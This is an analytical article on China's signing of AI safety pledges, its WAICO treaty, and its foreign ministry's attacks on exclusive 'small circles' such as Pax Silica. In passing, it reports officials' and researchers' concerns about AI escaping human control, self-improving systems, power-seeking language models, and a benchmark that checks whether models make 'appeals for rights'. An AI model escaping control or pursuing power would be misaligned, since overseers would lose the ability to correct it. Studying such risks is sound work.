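# China's participation in AI safety pledges and its opposition to exclusive governance groups

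## The pledges, the organizations and the phrase "small circles"

Since 2023 China has joined several international pledges on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI). Its government signed the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on the risks of advanced AI, at a British-led summit in November of that year. Six months later a Chinese company, Zhipu, signed safety commitments that the British and South Korean governments had put to AI developers. Over the same period China's foreign ministry has campaigned against countries that form exclusive groups on AI. That campaign fits awkwardly with China's signing of the Bletchley Declaration, which was drafted by members of groups Beijing condemns. Britain, the summit's host, belongs to several of them.

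The ministry calls such a club a 小圈子, or "small circle", a term about as negative as "clique" in English. In a typical use on 16 November 2026, a reporter asked the ministry's spokesperson, Mao Ning, whether a declaration on protecting AI supply chains, just signed by the United States and nine partners, would affect the coming meeting between President Xi Jinping and President Donald Trump. According to Yicai's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理* (2026), she replied that AI is the common wealth of all humanity, and that nobody should draw ideological lines in the field or build closed, exclusive small circles. The complaint is usually about closed groups of states that set AI rules, or restrict technology, without the countries affected. Officials also stretch the phrase to cover less. According to Global Times' *‘Small circles’, geopolitical calculations hurt Global South’s tech progress*, Mao's colleague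 Guo Jiakun used it in response to reports of a single US pilot project in Panama to certify and trace AI supply chains.

### What the pledges are about

Most of the pledges concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, counted OpenAI's o3 among the systems advancing the frontier and judged that Chinese firms such as DeepSeek were also building frontier models. The frontier moves quickly, so a list drawn up in late 2026 would leave those models out.

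The Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul Commitments), which companies made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, are voluntary. No law enforces them, so a signatory that drops one of its promises risks embarrassment but no penalty. By contrast, a Chinese regulation of July 2023 requires developers to register public chatbots and image generators with the government. Registration involves a safety and security assessment and giving regulators access to the model before launch. *AI Safety in China* (2025), a yearly review by the Beijing organization Concordia AI, counted 302 registered systems by the end of 2024.

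Some voluntary pledges ask a company to publish a safety framework, a document on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models. For example, if a developer fears that a future model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, its framework would specify how much help is too much and which tests would detect it. The framework would also commit the company to a response, such as keeping the model off the market until the safeguards work.

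A party risks little by signing a non-binding text, so people who study such texts look for "costly signals", acts that a party would be unlikely to take unless it meant what it said. Such signals can be hard to recognize. In October 2023 Andrew Yao, one of China's most famous computer scientists, co-authored a paper calling for tighter regulation of advanced AI. *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (Henshall, 2023) reports the views of Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, on the paper. Drexel noted that Chinese authorities do not usually welcome petitions, which would make Yao's signature risky and therefore informative. But he also suspected that the Chinese co-authors had cleared the paper with officials beforehand, in which case signing it may have carried very little risk.

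### Who acts for China

Several Chinese bodies are involved, and their roles differ. President Xi announces the largest initiatives himself. These include the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, a statement of principles for international AI governance, and the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body in Shanghai. UN Secretary-General António Guterres called WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 initiative, according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

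China's foreign ministry makes the statements about "small circles" and also handles treaties. Its minister, Wang Yi, signed the WAICO agreement. At Bletchley, however, the science ministry led the delegation, and its vice-minister, Wu Zhaohui, shared the stage at the opening session with the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo.

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology is less visible abroad and matters here mainly because of two organizations beneath it. Its think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), manages the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), whose members include private companies and universities. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a survey of government-linked Chinese institutions that work on AI safety, reports that CAICT has carried out third-party tests of AI systems since 2018. Much of the safety testing looks for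 problems such as gender bias, violent content and offences against "public order and morality". One of CAICT's benchmarks also checks whether a model makes "appeals for rights", which suggests that someone there has considered the risk of losing control of AI.

In December 2024 the alliance announced that 17 Chinese companies had signed its AI Safety Commitments (the Chinese Industry Commitments). The signatories included Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and younger firms such as DeepSeek. Zhipu also signed, making it the only company to sign both the Seoul and the Chinese commitments.

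The companies describe their pledge as industry self-regulation, but it reached the public through an alliance that a state think tank manages under a ministry's guidance. Singer argues that the ministry's backing gives the promises particular weight. As a precedent, working groups of the same alliance, under CAICT officials, produced recommendations and a joint "self-discipline" pledge in 2019 and 2020. These later became the basis of Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, so a voluntary pledge in China may be an early step toward regulation.

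Two other bodies work mostly on domestic governance. The cyberspace authorities register chatbots. A standards committee known as TC260 writes technical documents, including a September 2024 governance framework that covers the loss of human control and the misuse of AI in biology and cyberattacks.

### The groups that Chinese critics have in mind

Chinese critics of exclusive groups usually mean the G7, the technology coalitions around the United States, or the network of AI safety institutes. The G7, a forum of seven rich democracies, announced a code of conduct for AI developers on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened. The most prominent coalition is now Pax Silica, which the United States launched in December 2025 with Japan, South Korea, Australia, Singapore and Israel to strengthen technology supply chains. At the launch, the State Department denied that it aimed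 to isolate any one country. The members' latest text is the San Francisco Declaration, which Mao was asked about. It includes a promise to act together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Britain, India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates signed the declaration along with the six founders, and Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to follow, according to News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). The safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced models and help to write standards. Britain and the United States founded theirs in late 2023, and other governments copied them. In November 2024 the institutes formed an international network without China, which had no national institute at that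 point.

US export controls on advanced chips explain some of the tension, although Washington sets them alone and not through a group. The Commerce Department tightened them two weeks before Bletchley. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, it tightened them again on 16 November 2026, three days before Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen.

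### The main moves, October 2023 to November 2026

The entries for 2024 largely follow Concordia AI's chronology. "Convener" means whoever called the meeting or put forward the text.

| Date | Move | Who acted for China | Convener | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | China publishes the Global AI Governance Initiative | State | China | No |
| November 2023 | China signs the Bletchley Declaration | State | Britain | No |
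| March 2024 | China co-sponsors a UN General Assembly resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy AI" | State | United States | No |
| May 2024 | Chinese and US officials hold their first dialogue on AI | State | China and the United States | No joint text |
| May 2024 | Zhipu signs the Seoul Commitments | Company | Britain and South Korea | No |
| July 2024 | The UN General Assembly adopts a Chinese resolution on AI capacity-building, with the United States as a co-sponsor | State | China | No |
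| July 2024 | The World AI Conference publishes the Shanghai Declaration | State | China | No |
| November 2024 | Xi and President Joe Biden agree that humans must keep control over the use of nuclear weapons | State | China and the United States | No |
| December 2024 | 17 companies sign the Chinese Industry Commitments | Companies | AIIA and CAICT | No |
| February 2025 | China signs the statement of the Paris AI summit; the United States and Britain decline | State | France | No |
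| July 2025 | China publishes a global governance action plan and proposes WAICO | State | China | No |
| July 2026 | China and other founding members sign the WAICO agreement | State | China | Yes, for states that ratify it |
| September 2026 | Xi and Trump agree on an AI dialogue and a safety channel | State | United States | No |
| 6 November 2026 | China's legislature ratifies the WAICO agreement | State | China | Yes |
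| 16 November 2026 | The foreign ministry criticises small circles after the San Francisco Declaration | State | United States | China is not a party |
| 19 November 2026 | Xi and Trump discuss AI risks in Shenzhen | State | China | No detailed text announced |

The WAICO agreement is the only treaty here. EIN Presswire's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) reports 29 signatory countries in July. By November there were 38 founding members and China had been the first to ratify, according to a foreign ministry briefing reported in Cao and Sun's *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026). China's lawmakers dealt with the agreement in the same sitting as a revised Water Law and a law on Antarctic activities, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). Russia's decree accepting the agreement took effect on 26 November, according to Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества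 в области ИИ* (2026).

The two meetings between Xi and Trump deserve less weight. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, relays a White House statement that the new dialogue would meet by November. In mid-November, however, VOA reported that a mechanism for the two governments to warn each other of serious AI incidents, which officials had discussed in September, was still not working. After the Shenzhen meeting, Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ, in *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), could find no details of what they would be or when the two governments would negotiate them. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on the subject, in which Xi calls for coordination against AI safety risks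 and for AI to remain under human control.

There are three explanations for this record. Beijing says its conduct is consistent because it joins open processes and opposes exclusive ones. A second explanation is that China joins or criticises efforts depending on which choice increases its influence. A third is that the signatures reflect a worry about severe AI risks that Chinese officials, scientists and companies increasingly share.

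## Beijing's account: open processes are acceptable, exclusive groups are not

Chinese officials were making this argument before the Bletchley summit, when they had no conduct there to explain, which lends it some credibility. In July 2023, at a UN Security Council meeting on AI, China's ambassador Zhang Jun accused "a certain country" of hindering the technological development of others. He also asked for a "non-discriminatory environment" with equal access, according to South China Morning Post's *China says 'a certain country' is hindering the tech development of others*. Three months later, Xi turned the complaint into a formal proposal.

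### The Global AI Governance Initiative

Xi announced the Initiative on 18 October 2023 in his speech opening the third Belt and Road Forum (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative*, 2023). The Bletchley summit opened two weeks later. China also sent the text to the UN Secretary-General (China's UN mission, *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, 2023). One clause reads much like a response to the chip controls that the United States had just tightened.

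Most governments could sign most of the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023), which holds that AI should benefit people, protect their privacy and stay under human control. The contentious part is one paragraph, in which China claims that every country has an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever its size, strength or "social system", a term that covers, among other things, whether a country is a democracy or a one-party state. China then opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI". The next sentence extends the objection to barriers that arise from "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures", which would include measures that one country takes alone, such as the US chip controls.

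China asks for rules that rest on broad consensus, a greater say for developing countries, and discussions within the UN on an international body to govern AI. These positions commit China to less than they might seem to, because supporting discussions obliges it to do little. If decisions need consensus, every participant, including China, has something close to a veto.

The Initiative contains two complaints, one about groups that hold other countries back and one about rules that a few countries write for everyone. Officials tend to combine them, but a group could easily deserve only one.

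The official Chinese text of the Initiative is also narrower than the English. In the Chinese, China opposes exclusive groups that *maliciously* (恶意) obstruct other countries' AI and coercive measures that *maliciously* cut the supply chain. The English version omits the adverb both times. The omission matters when applying the standard, because malice depends on motive, and governments that restrict technology nearly always cite security. Neither version uses the phrase "small circles"; the Chinese text uses the drier term 排他性集团, "exclusive group".

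China followed up at the UN with a General Assembly resolution in July 2024 on capacity-building, which in practice means helping poorer countries acquire the infrastructure and skills to use AI. The Assembly adopted it by consensus, as foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun noted in remarks reported by the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao in October 2026. China then set up a "Group of Friends" to promote the subject and published a plan to carry out the resolution. In the plan, which appears in the Government of China's *Contribution by China to the CSTD 2025-2026 priority theme* (2025), Beijing promised ten training programmes by the end of 2025, mainly for developing countries. These steps support Beijing's claim that it accepts open processes, since every UN member sits in the General Assembly. The evidence would be stronger if the resolution had required a sacrifice from China.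 Training foreign officials to use AI is inexpensive, and some of them may go on to buy Chinese products.

### The statements of 2026

By 2026 the foreign ministry had condensed these clauses into a stock reply, which its spokespeople gave to very different questions. On 16 July a reporter asked about foreign coverage of Shanghai's World AI Conference, including an article in *The Economist* that called Chinese open-source AI a "trap". Spokesperson Lin Jian answered that China opposes ideological lines and "technological blockades", according to Global Times (2026).

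Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the US developer Anthropic, argued in an essay on 12 September for slowing frontier AI development. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that he also wanted Washington to keep its restrictions on chip sales to China, because he thought a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. Guo replied two days later that fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would only hamper global governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026).

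The next day a reporter asked Guo how China itself assessed the risks, and he was much less dismissive. Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) reports that he called for promptly strengthening safeguards to stop AI from getting out of control. He added that no single country or company could solve the problem and that the UN should be the main channel. Across the two answers, Guo accepted much of Amodei's worry but rejected the idea that keeping China behind is part of the solution.

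Fu Cong, China's current UN ambassador, made the fullest case against exclusive groups at the Security Council on 23 September. According to etnet's *【ＡＩ】中國常駐聯合國代表傅聰：堅持AI發展與安全並重，不應政治化* (2026), he said that countries which form exclusive small circles and force others to pick a side are turning technology into a political tool to help a few powers keep a monopoly. He argued that this slows technological progress everywhere, gives small and medium-sized countries fewer chances to develop, and splits technical standards until systems no longer work together, which he called a hidden danger to global security. The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa reports that he also said every state may choose its own AI products and services according to its needs and market principles, a sovereignty principle that also suits China's interest in selling AI products.

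Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told the same meeting that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control", according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. Whatever Beijing's motives, this helped Fu's case because it showed Washington arguing against a role for the UN.

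The statements became more frequent in November. On the 12th a reporter asked Mao Ning about a Chinese university, allegedly close to the military, that had reportedly bought Nvidia chips in breach of US export limits. She said she did not know the details but objected to Washington's "discriminatory lists" and its stretching of the concept of national security, according to etnet. Four days later, in her reply about the San Francisco Declaration, she objected to "closed, exclusive small circles". On the 24th Fu spoke at the Security Council again and warned against technological barriers and confrontation between blocs, the Egyptian outlet El Balad reported.

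Only two of these statements, Fu's in September and Mao's on 16 November, contain the words "small circles". In the others, officials complain about blockades, lists or blocs, and several of the answers are not about any group.

### The San Francisco Declaration

The United States and its nine partners signed the declaration on 15 November 2026. The short text, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), bans nothing by itself. The signatories say they will together protect "sensitive technologies" and the infrastructure that AI supply chains depend on, such as ports, power systems and communications networks. Sensitive technologies are goods, software, materials and know-how that would give "hostile actors" a military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage.

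They also reaffirm in the declaration that they will cooperate in enforcing their "respective policies" on such technology. The actual restrictions are therefore national ones, above all the US export controls. Five proposed working groups are to carry out this cooperation.

The signatories do not name China, but the timing left little doubt that the pact was aimed at it. Tseng (2026) reports in *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* that the US Commerce Department released a new rule at almost the same time. The article appeared in The Epoch Times, a newspaper hostile to the Chinese government. The rule aims to stop companies with headquarters in China from using advanced US chips through data centres in third countries. It may therefore affect business in countries that did not sign the pact, which is the kind of harm to outsiders that Fu had described in September.

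Pax Silica, the coalition behind the declaration, has more participants than the declaration has signatories. Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026) adds Britain to the six founders. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) lists 21 participants by June, including Argentina, Kazakhstan and the European Union. *Handshakes and the 'Silicon Curtain'*, an editorial in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, gives 26 by late November.

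People's Daily's *China's blueprint for global AI governance* placed Pax Silica among the "small yards with high fences" that it says rich countries put up to hold back China and the developing world. The United States responds that China used coercion first. When India joined in February 2026, Jacob Helberg, the US official in charge, said the members were rejecting "weaponised dependency", according to Lokmat Times' *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency* (2026). International Energy Agency data cited by The Standard give his argument some support, since China is the leading refiner of 19 out of 20 strategic minerals, with an average share of around 70 percent. But Pax Silica can be both defensive and competitive, and Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* (2026) describes the aim as a coalition of trusted partners to compete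 with China.

### The argument in steps

Put together from these texts, Beijing's argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Every country has an equal right to develop and use AI.
2. A group violates that right if it chooses members by ideology or alliance, if its purpose is to hold other countries back, and if outsiders pay for it in lost technology or split standards.
3. The Pax Silica countries picked each other as "aligned partners", and they help to enforce controls that deny China technology. Their group is therefore objectionable.
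4. The governments at Bletchley included China, discussed a risk that all of them face, and denied nobody any technology. Their meeting was therefore acceptable.
5. China can sign the Bletchley Declaration and condemn the San Francisco Declaration under the same rule.

If this account is right, China conceded nothing by signing at Bletchley. It accepted no limits on its own technology and endorsed nobody else's. It had already called for AI to stay under human control in its own Initiative two weeks earlier, and its delegate Wu Zhaohui repeated the equal-rights clause at the summit. Britain's membership in groups that Beijing dislikes also fits this account. On this view, Beijing objects to what a group does, so Britain can host an acceptable summit one year and join an unacceptable coalition another.

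The fourth step is the weakest. Britain decided whom to invite to Bletchley, and most of the world's governments were not there. If "open" means that any country may take part, the summit was not open and China should have objected to it. To be consistent, Beijing must mean something looser, such as that no country was shut out for ideological reasons. A more cynical reading is that Beijing considers a process open if China is invited.

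### Size, exclusion or restriction

The cynic's suggestion can be checked, at least partly, by comparing cases in which Beijing took a position.

| Case | Members | Includes China? | Restricts technology? | Beijing's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Invited governments | Yes | No | Signed |
| UN capacity-building resolution, 2024 | All UN members | Yes | No | Proposed it |
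| US–China talks on AI, 2026 | 2 | Yes | No | Supports them |
| US chip controls | 1 | No | Yes | Condemns them |
| US supply-chain pilot in Panama | 2 | No | Traces and certifies | Condemned as a small circle |
| San Francisco Declaration, 2026 | 10 | No | Yes, through national rules | Condemned as a small circle |

Beijing clearly does not object to small membership itself. On 23 October 2026 Wang Yi, the foreign minister, told two American visitors that China and the United States, as "first-tier" AI countries, should work out globally applicable rules and standards together, according to UDN's *大陸外長王毅：中美有責任共同發展、管控AI* (2026). The remark is hard to reconcile with the complaint about a few countries writing rules for everyone, and with Mao's assurance in June, which Global Times reported, that AI is not the exclusive domain of major powers. Beijing could say that the two governments would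 only prepare proposals for others to consider, but Wang did not say that in UDN's account.

Exclusion and restriction are harder to separate because they nearly always occur together in the table. A group that excluded China but restricted nothing would help distinguish them. The G7's code of conduct and the network of AI safety institutes both come close, but none of the 2026 statements above mentions either. The chip controls provide some weak evidence that restriction is the main grievance. Washington imposes them alone, so there is no group to exclude China from, yet Chinese officials object in almost the same words.

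Beijing's objection can't be to restriction in general, because in April 2025, during a tariff dispute with Washington, China began to require licences for exports of seven rare-earth elements and did not describe this as a barrier to anyone's development. The description that fits best is more specific than any of the three candidates. It is that Beijing objects to restrictions that affect China and that China had no part in setting. Panama fits this description less well, since certifying a supply chain withholds nothing. Beijing presumably expects that certificates will later be used to exclude Chinese components.

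### Whether the standard is elastic

Critics can fairly say that a phrase which covers both a ten-country declaration and a pilot project in Panama will cover anything the United States does with a partner. They can also apply it to WAICO, since The Standard treats WAICO and Pax Silica as rival blocs that "eerily echo NATO and the Warsaw Pact". Guo offers as proof of WAICO's openness that more countries are welcome to join. By that test Pax Silica is fairly open too, since it has roughly quadrupled its membership in a year, and Kazakhstan belongs to both groups.

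Beijing's best reply is to judge a group by how it affects the countries outside it, rather than by its membership. A country that stays out of WAICO can still buy the same chips as before, whereas ten governments may be cooperating through Pax Silica to keep those chips from some countries outside it. This difference gives the standard some content. It implies that Beijing should tolerate a Western group that merely tests models without China, and should object to a Chinese-led group that withheld technology from outsiders.

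The reply is weaker when security is involved. China says that its rare-earth licences protect national security, and the United States says the same of its chip controls. Only the word "maliciously" in the Chinese text distinguishes the two, and each government is confident that the other's controls are the malicious ones. In the Initiative, China accepts that countries should work together to keep terrorists and criminal groups from misusing AI, so it must regard some restrictions as legitimate, but it doesn't propose how to decide which ones or who would decide.

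## Two outside explanations: diplomatic advantage and concern about risk

Beijing's explanation is hard to test from its own statements, because a government that signed safety pledges purely for influence would say it favours openness, and so would one that was badly frightened of AI. Analysts outside the Chinese state have therefore looked for other motives. Those who study China's diplomacy tend to find a pursuit of advantage, while those who study its scientists and safety institutes are more likely to find real worry about the technology.

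### The case for advantage

One explanation is that China gains diplomatically from both positions while giving up little. The declaration it signed at Bletchley was not binding, and signing gave China a seat in talks where it can try to soften drafts before they become final. Criticising exclusive groups also requires little of China, and it appeals to developing countries that have no place in those groups. If enough governments come to accept that every country has an equal right to AI, US export controls start to look like a violation of that right.

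*China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu 2026) gives the fullest recent version of this argument. Arindrajit Basu, a researcher at Leiden University, wrote the essay for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. Basu writes that for years China gained influence abroad by exporting equipment, such as 5G networks and facial recognition systems, along with the technical standards that governed it. Its ideas about how states should control the internet won little support at first. Basu thinks that China now wants to shape the rules for AI directly, and that the United States has made this easier by withdrawing from several bodies where governments discuss such rules.

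Basu's main evidence comes from the UN, where China and Zambia co-chair the Group of Friends on AI capacity-building, which has about eighty members. He expects WAICO to complement this group. WAICO's members would first agree on a position, and China would then use that agreement to coordinate what they say at the UN. If this works, a proposal developed in Shanghai could have the support of dozens of governments before it reaches the UN.

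This argument does not require Beijing to be unusually cynical. Basu compares China's aims with those of the United States, which built an internet regime that reflected democratic values and also benefited Western companies.

The Strategist's *Keep an eye on China's AI governance offensive* (2026), published on the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's website, is much harsher and calls Beijing's efforts "largely self-serving". It treats Xi's July 2026 speech at the World AI Conference, in which he opposed "overstretching the national security concept", as a brazen attack on US technology restrictions. It also quotes Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, who says China wants access to foreign models, chips and research "because that is what it needs at this stage".

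Gao's remark implies that if China favours open access because it is behind, its enthusiasm should fade as it catches up. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) cites July 2026 reports by Reuters and the Financial Times that Chinese authorities were considering tighter export controls on advanced AI models. By late October, Concordia AI was explaining "China's new AI export controls" to its readers, though it said they did not mean the end of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The controls may support the advantage account, but the motive is uncertain. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* on Xi's speech, thought it unclear whether the restrictions then under discussion reflected genuine concern about how AI systems behave or a fear of leaking know-how.

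At the same conference, Alvin Wang Graylin of the Asia Society heard what Chinese companies and experts want from Washington. They most often asked it to remove Chinese firms from its sanctions and export-control lists. Several also argued that the chip controls make AI less safe, because a laboratory short of computing power will cut corners on testing. By this argument, Washington would allow China more chips if it really cared about safety. The claim may be correct, but it also clearly serves Chinese interests, and it shows how easily safety arguments can be used against export controls.

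According to Graylin, sceptics see each Chinese offer as "low-cost for Beijing but consequential for Washington", since taking a company off a list transfers real capability in exchange for goodwill. He thinks they are "right about motive but wrong about consequence". He means that Washington should judge an arrangement by whether it improves on having none, whatever China's reasons for offering it.

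Several analysts expect most of the benefit to China to come from developing countries. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, describes WAICO as a route for "pushing the Global South onto China's AI stack", meaning its chips, models and software. She thinks the offer appeals to governments that can't afford the best American models and dislike taking rules from institutions they did not build. In *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of comments from the Bratislava think tank CEIAS, Veronika Blablová doubts that WAICO's written principles will matter much. She expects it to serve China by "building a standing constituency for its UN positions" and by opening channels for Chinese AI. Chinese norms might then spread with the products, without any formal agreement.

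Another contributor to that collection, Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, stresses that an organization's routine work, such as training officials and convening governments, gradually influences what they regard as normal practice. He sees this as a danger because he thinks China would make state control of information normal.

Basu Chandola of the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, calls the strategy "selective shaping". India's World reports his view that China is concentrating on areas where it has an edge, such as technical standards and coalitions of developing countries, rather than trying to redesign all of AI governance.

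How much advantage China has gained is less clear. Basu wrote in May 2026 that developing countries had not backed the new institutions Beijing was proposing, but that judgment is partly out of date because WAICO has since been founded and has grown. Schaefer, writing just after the signing, wanted to see a broader range of countries before she would believe that WAICO was gaining traction, and noted that China's earlier attempts to found technology-governance bodies had not gone particularly well. The Strategist similarly notes that a treaty on weapons in space, which China and Russia proposed in 2008 and revised in 2014, attracted few supporters. These doubts don't count against diplomatic advantage as an explanation, since governments often pursue influence and fail to get it.

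The diplomatic advantage explanation is weak mainly because it can account for almost anything China does. It can explain signing a text as a way to gain a place in the discussions, and refusing as a way to keep freedom of action. To be worth testing, it has to rule something out, most naturally that China would make a serious sacrifice to reduce AI risk without getting something else in return.

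Some of the work on severe risk inside China is also hard to explain as a search for diplomatic advantage, because it is in Chinese, highly technical and unlikely to impress foreign ministries in Africa or Latin America.

### How the worry spread from scientists to officials

According to the explanation based on concern about risk, a small group of scientists and advisers came to believe that advanced AI could be catastrophic, said so for years, and slowly persuaded parts of the state. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) gives a detailed account based on dozens of interviews, and finds such concerns among Chinese technical experts from the late 2010s. In 2021 an advisory body to the science ministry published ethical norms, in which it said that AI should always stay under human control. The advisory body's chair was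 Xue Lan, a Tsinghua University policy scholar who also advises China's cabinet.

In May 2023, Chinese academics and industry leaders signed a one-sentence international statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Andrew Yao, the computer scientist whose 2023 paper raised the question of costly signals, was more direct at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024. He said that people had found a way to create a new species far more powerful than themselves, and that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Yao is in very good standing (Xi has publicly praised his scientific work), and the conference had official backing.

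Chinese research on AI safety grew over the same period. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on the safety of frontier models, including work on misuse in biology and on whether language models seek power. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) described a "significant shift" over two years in how China's AI community viewed and discussed safety.

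Officials followed, at first in vague terms. In a July 2024 decision, the Communist Party's leadership called for a system to supervise AI safety. ChinaTalk's *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* treats this as the most telling sign of official concern at the time, because the call appeared in a section about large-scale threats to the public, such as natural disasters. But Singer and colleagues point out that the official explanation of the decision mentioned jobs, privacy and international norms, which are very different concerns from human extinction.

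In April 2025 the scientist Zheng Nanning briefed the Politburo, the party's top policy body, at a study session on AI. The official summary of the session warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response. Three months later, Zheng warned that people could lose control of AI systems that repeatedly improve themselves, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on that year's World AI Conference. He may not have told the Politburo this, but its members had at least heard from someone who believed it.

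By 2026 Chinese institutions were more specific about AI risks. The standards committee TC260 set up a working group on AI safety, and CAICT added frontier risks to its safety benchmark in February, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. In his July speech Xi referred to "loss of control" (失控), which Arcesati believes is his first known mention of that risk specifically for AI. In September the cyberspace regulator raised the same risk, and TC260 issued a third version of its safety governance framework. Paul Triolo, Graylin's colleague at the Asia Society, called Xi's remarks on safety "groundbreaking" and said a leading safety researcher had joked that they "could have been written by me".

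A sceptic can answer that much of this evidence depends on translation. DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) explains that the Chinese word 安全 means both "safety" and "security", and that Xi constantly uses it to mean state security. People close to Chinese regulators told Graylin that in practice AI safety means security and control of information. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) concludes that key parts of the official approach are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". A chatbot that refuses to discuss a protest has passed a Chinese safety test, but that result doesn't show whether it would help someone make a nerve agent.

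Official calls for "AI safety" should therefore count as little evidence of concern about risk unless they name the danger. By that test, the party's 2024 decision is weak evidence and Xi's 2026 speech is considerably stronger, although Arcesati still could not tell from the speech whether China's leaders worry, as Western researchers do, about AI systems pursuing the wrong goals.

Even a statement that names the danger can have a diplomatic purpose. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a government white paper that seems to be the first document directly from the central government to highlight the combined risk of AI and dual-use chemicals, which have both civilian and weapons uses. But the white paper did not mention AI in its sections on nuclear and biological issues. Concordia AI suggests that China may have wanted to advertise an international workshop it had led on AI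 and chemical safety.

In the DigiChina forum, Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a political-risk consultancy, notes that Chinese officials treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem when Chinese models lagged, and began to stress it as those models approached the frontier. They may have realised that a dangerous system could now come from a Chinese laboratory, or they may have decided that a country that wants to lead on AI has to sound responsible about it. Lu leaves open whether the shift is "strategic or opportunistic".

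China's laws on AI have changed more slowly than its official speeches on the subject. China added a clause on AI when it revised its Cybersecurity Law in 2025, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* found no new legal requirement in the clause.

### The China AI Safety and Development Association

Supporters of either explanation can cite the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which China presented in February 2025 as its counterpart to the British and American safety institutes.

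The idea came largely from the scientists. By mid-2024 prominent Chinese researchers wanted a national institute. According to ChinaTalk, Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the technology company Baidu, argued publicly that July for a Chinese institute that could join the growing network. Singer and colleagues describe a scramble over the following months, in which new institutes opened in Beijing and Shanghai and websites appeared claiming to represent a Chinese national institute. In September Zeng Yi, a scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, showed a slide at the UN naming a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", but no official announcement followed.

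Some Chinese experts attended parts of the international network's first meeting that November, but China was not a member. DigiChina reports several guesses about why. China's bureaucracy may have been slow, or the organizers may have wanted only like-minded partners. Chinese officials may also have feared the embarrassment of founding an institute and then not being invited. CnAISDA debuted three months later at a side event of the Paris AI summit.

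It has eight members:

- Tsinghua University
- Peking University
- the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences
- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence
- the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory
- the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- CAICT
- the China Center for Information Industry Development

Unlike the others, the last of these has little connection to AI. It belongs to the industry ministry and coordinates bodies such as the semiconductor industry association. Singer and colleagues think it may provide administrative support, or may be there to represent industrial development among so many people who worry about safety. Tsinghua is the centre of the network and supplies its address and telephone number. The network's best-known advocate is Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who now heads a Tsinghua research centre.

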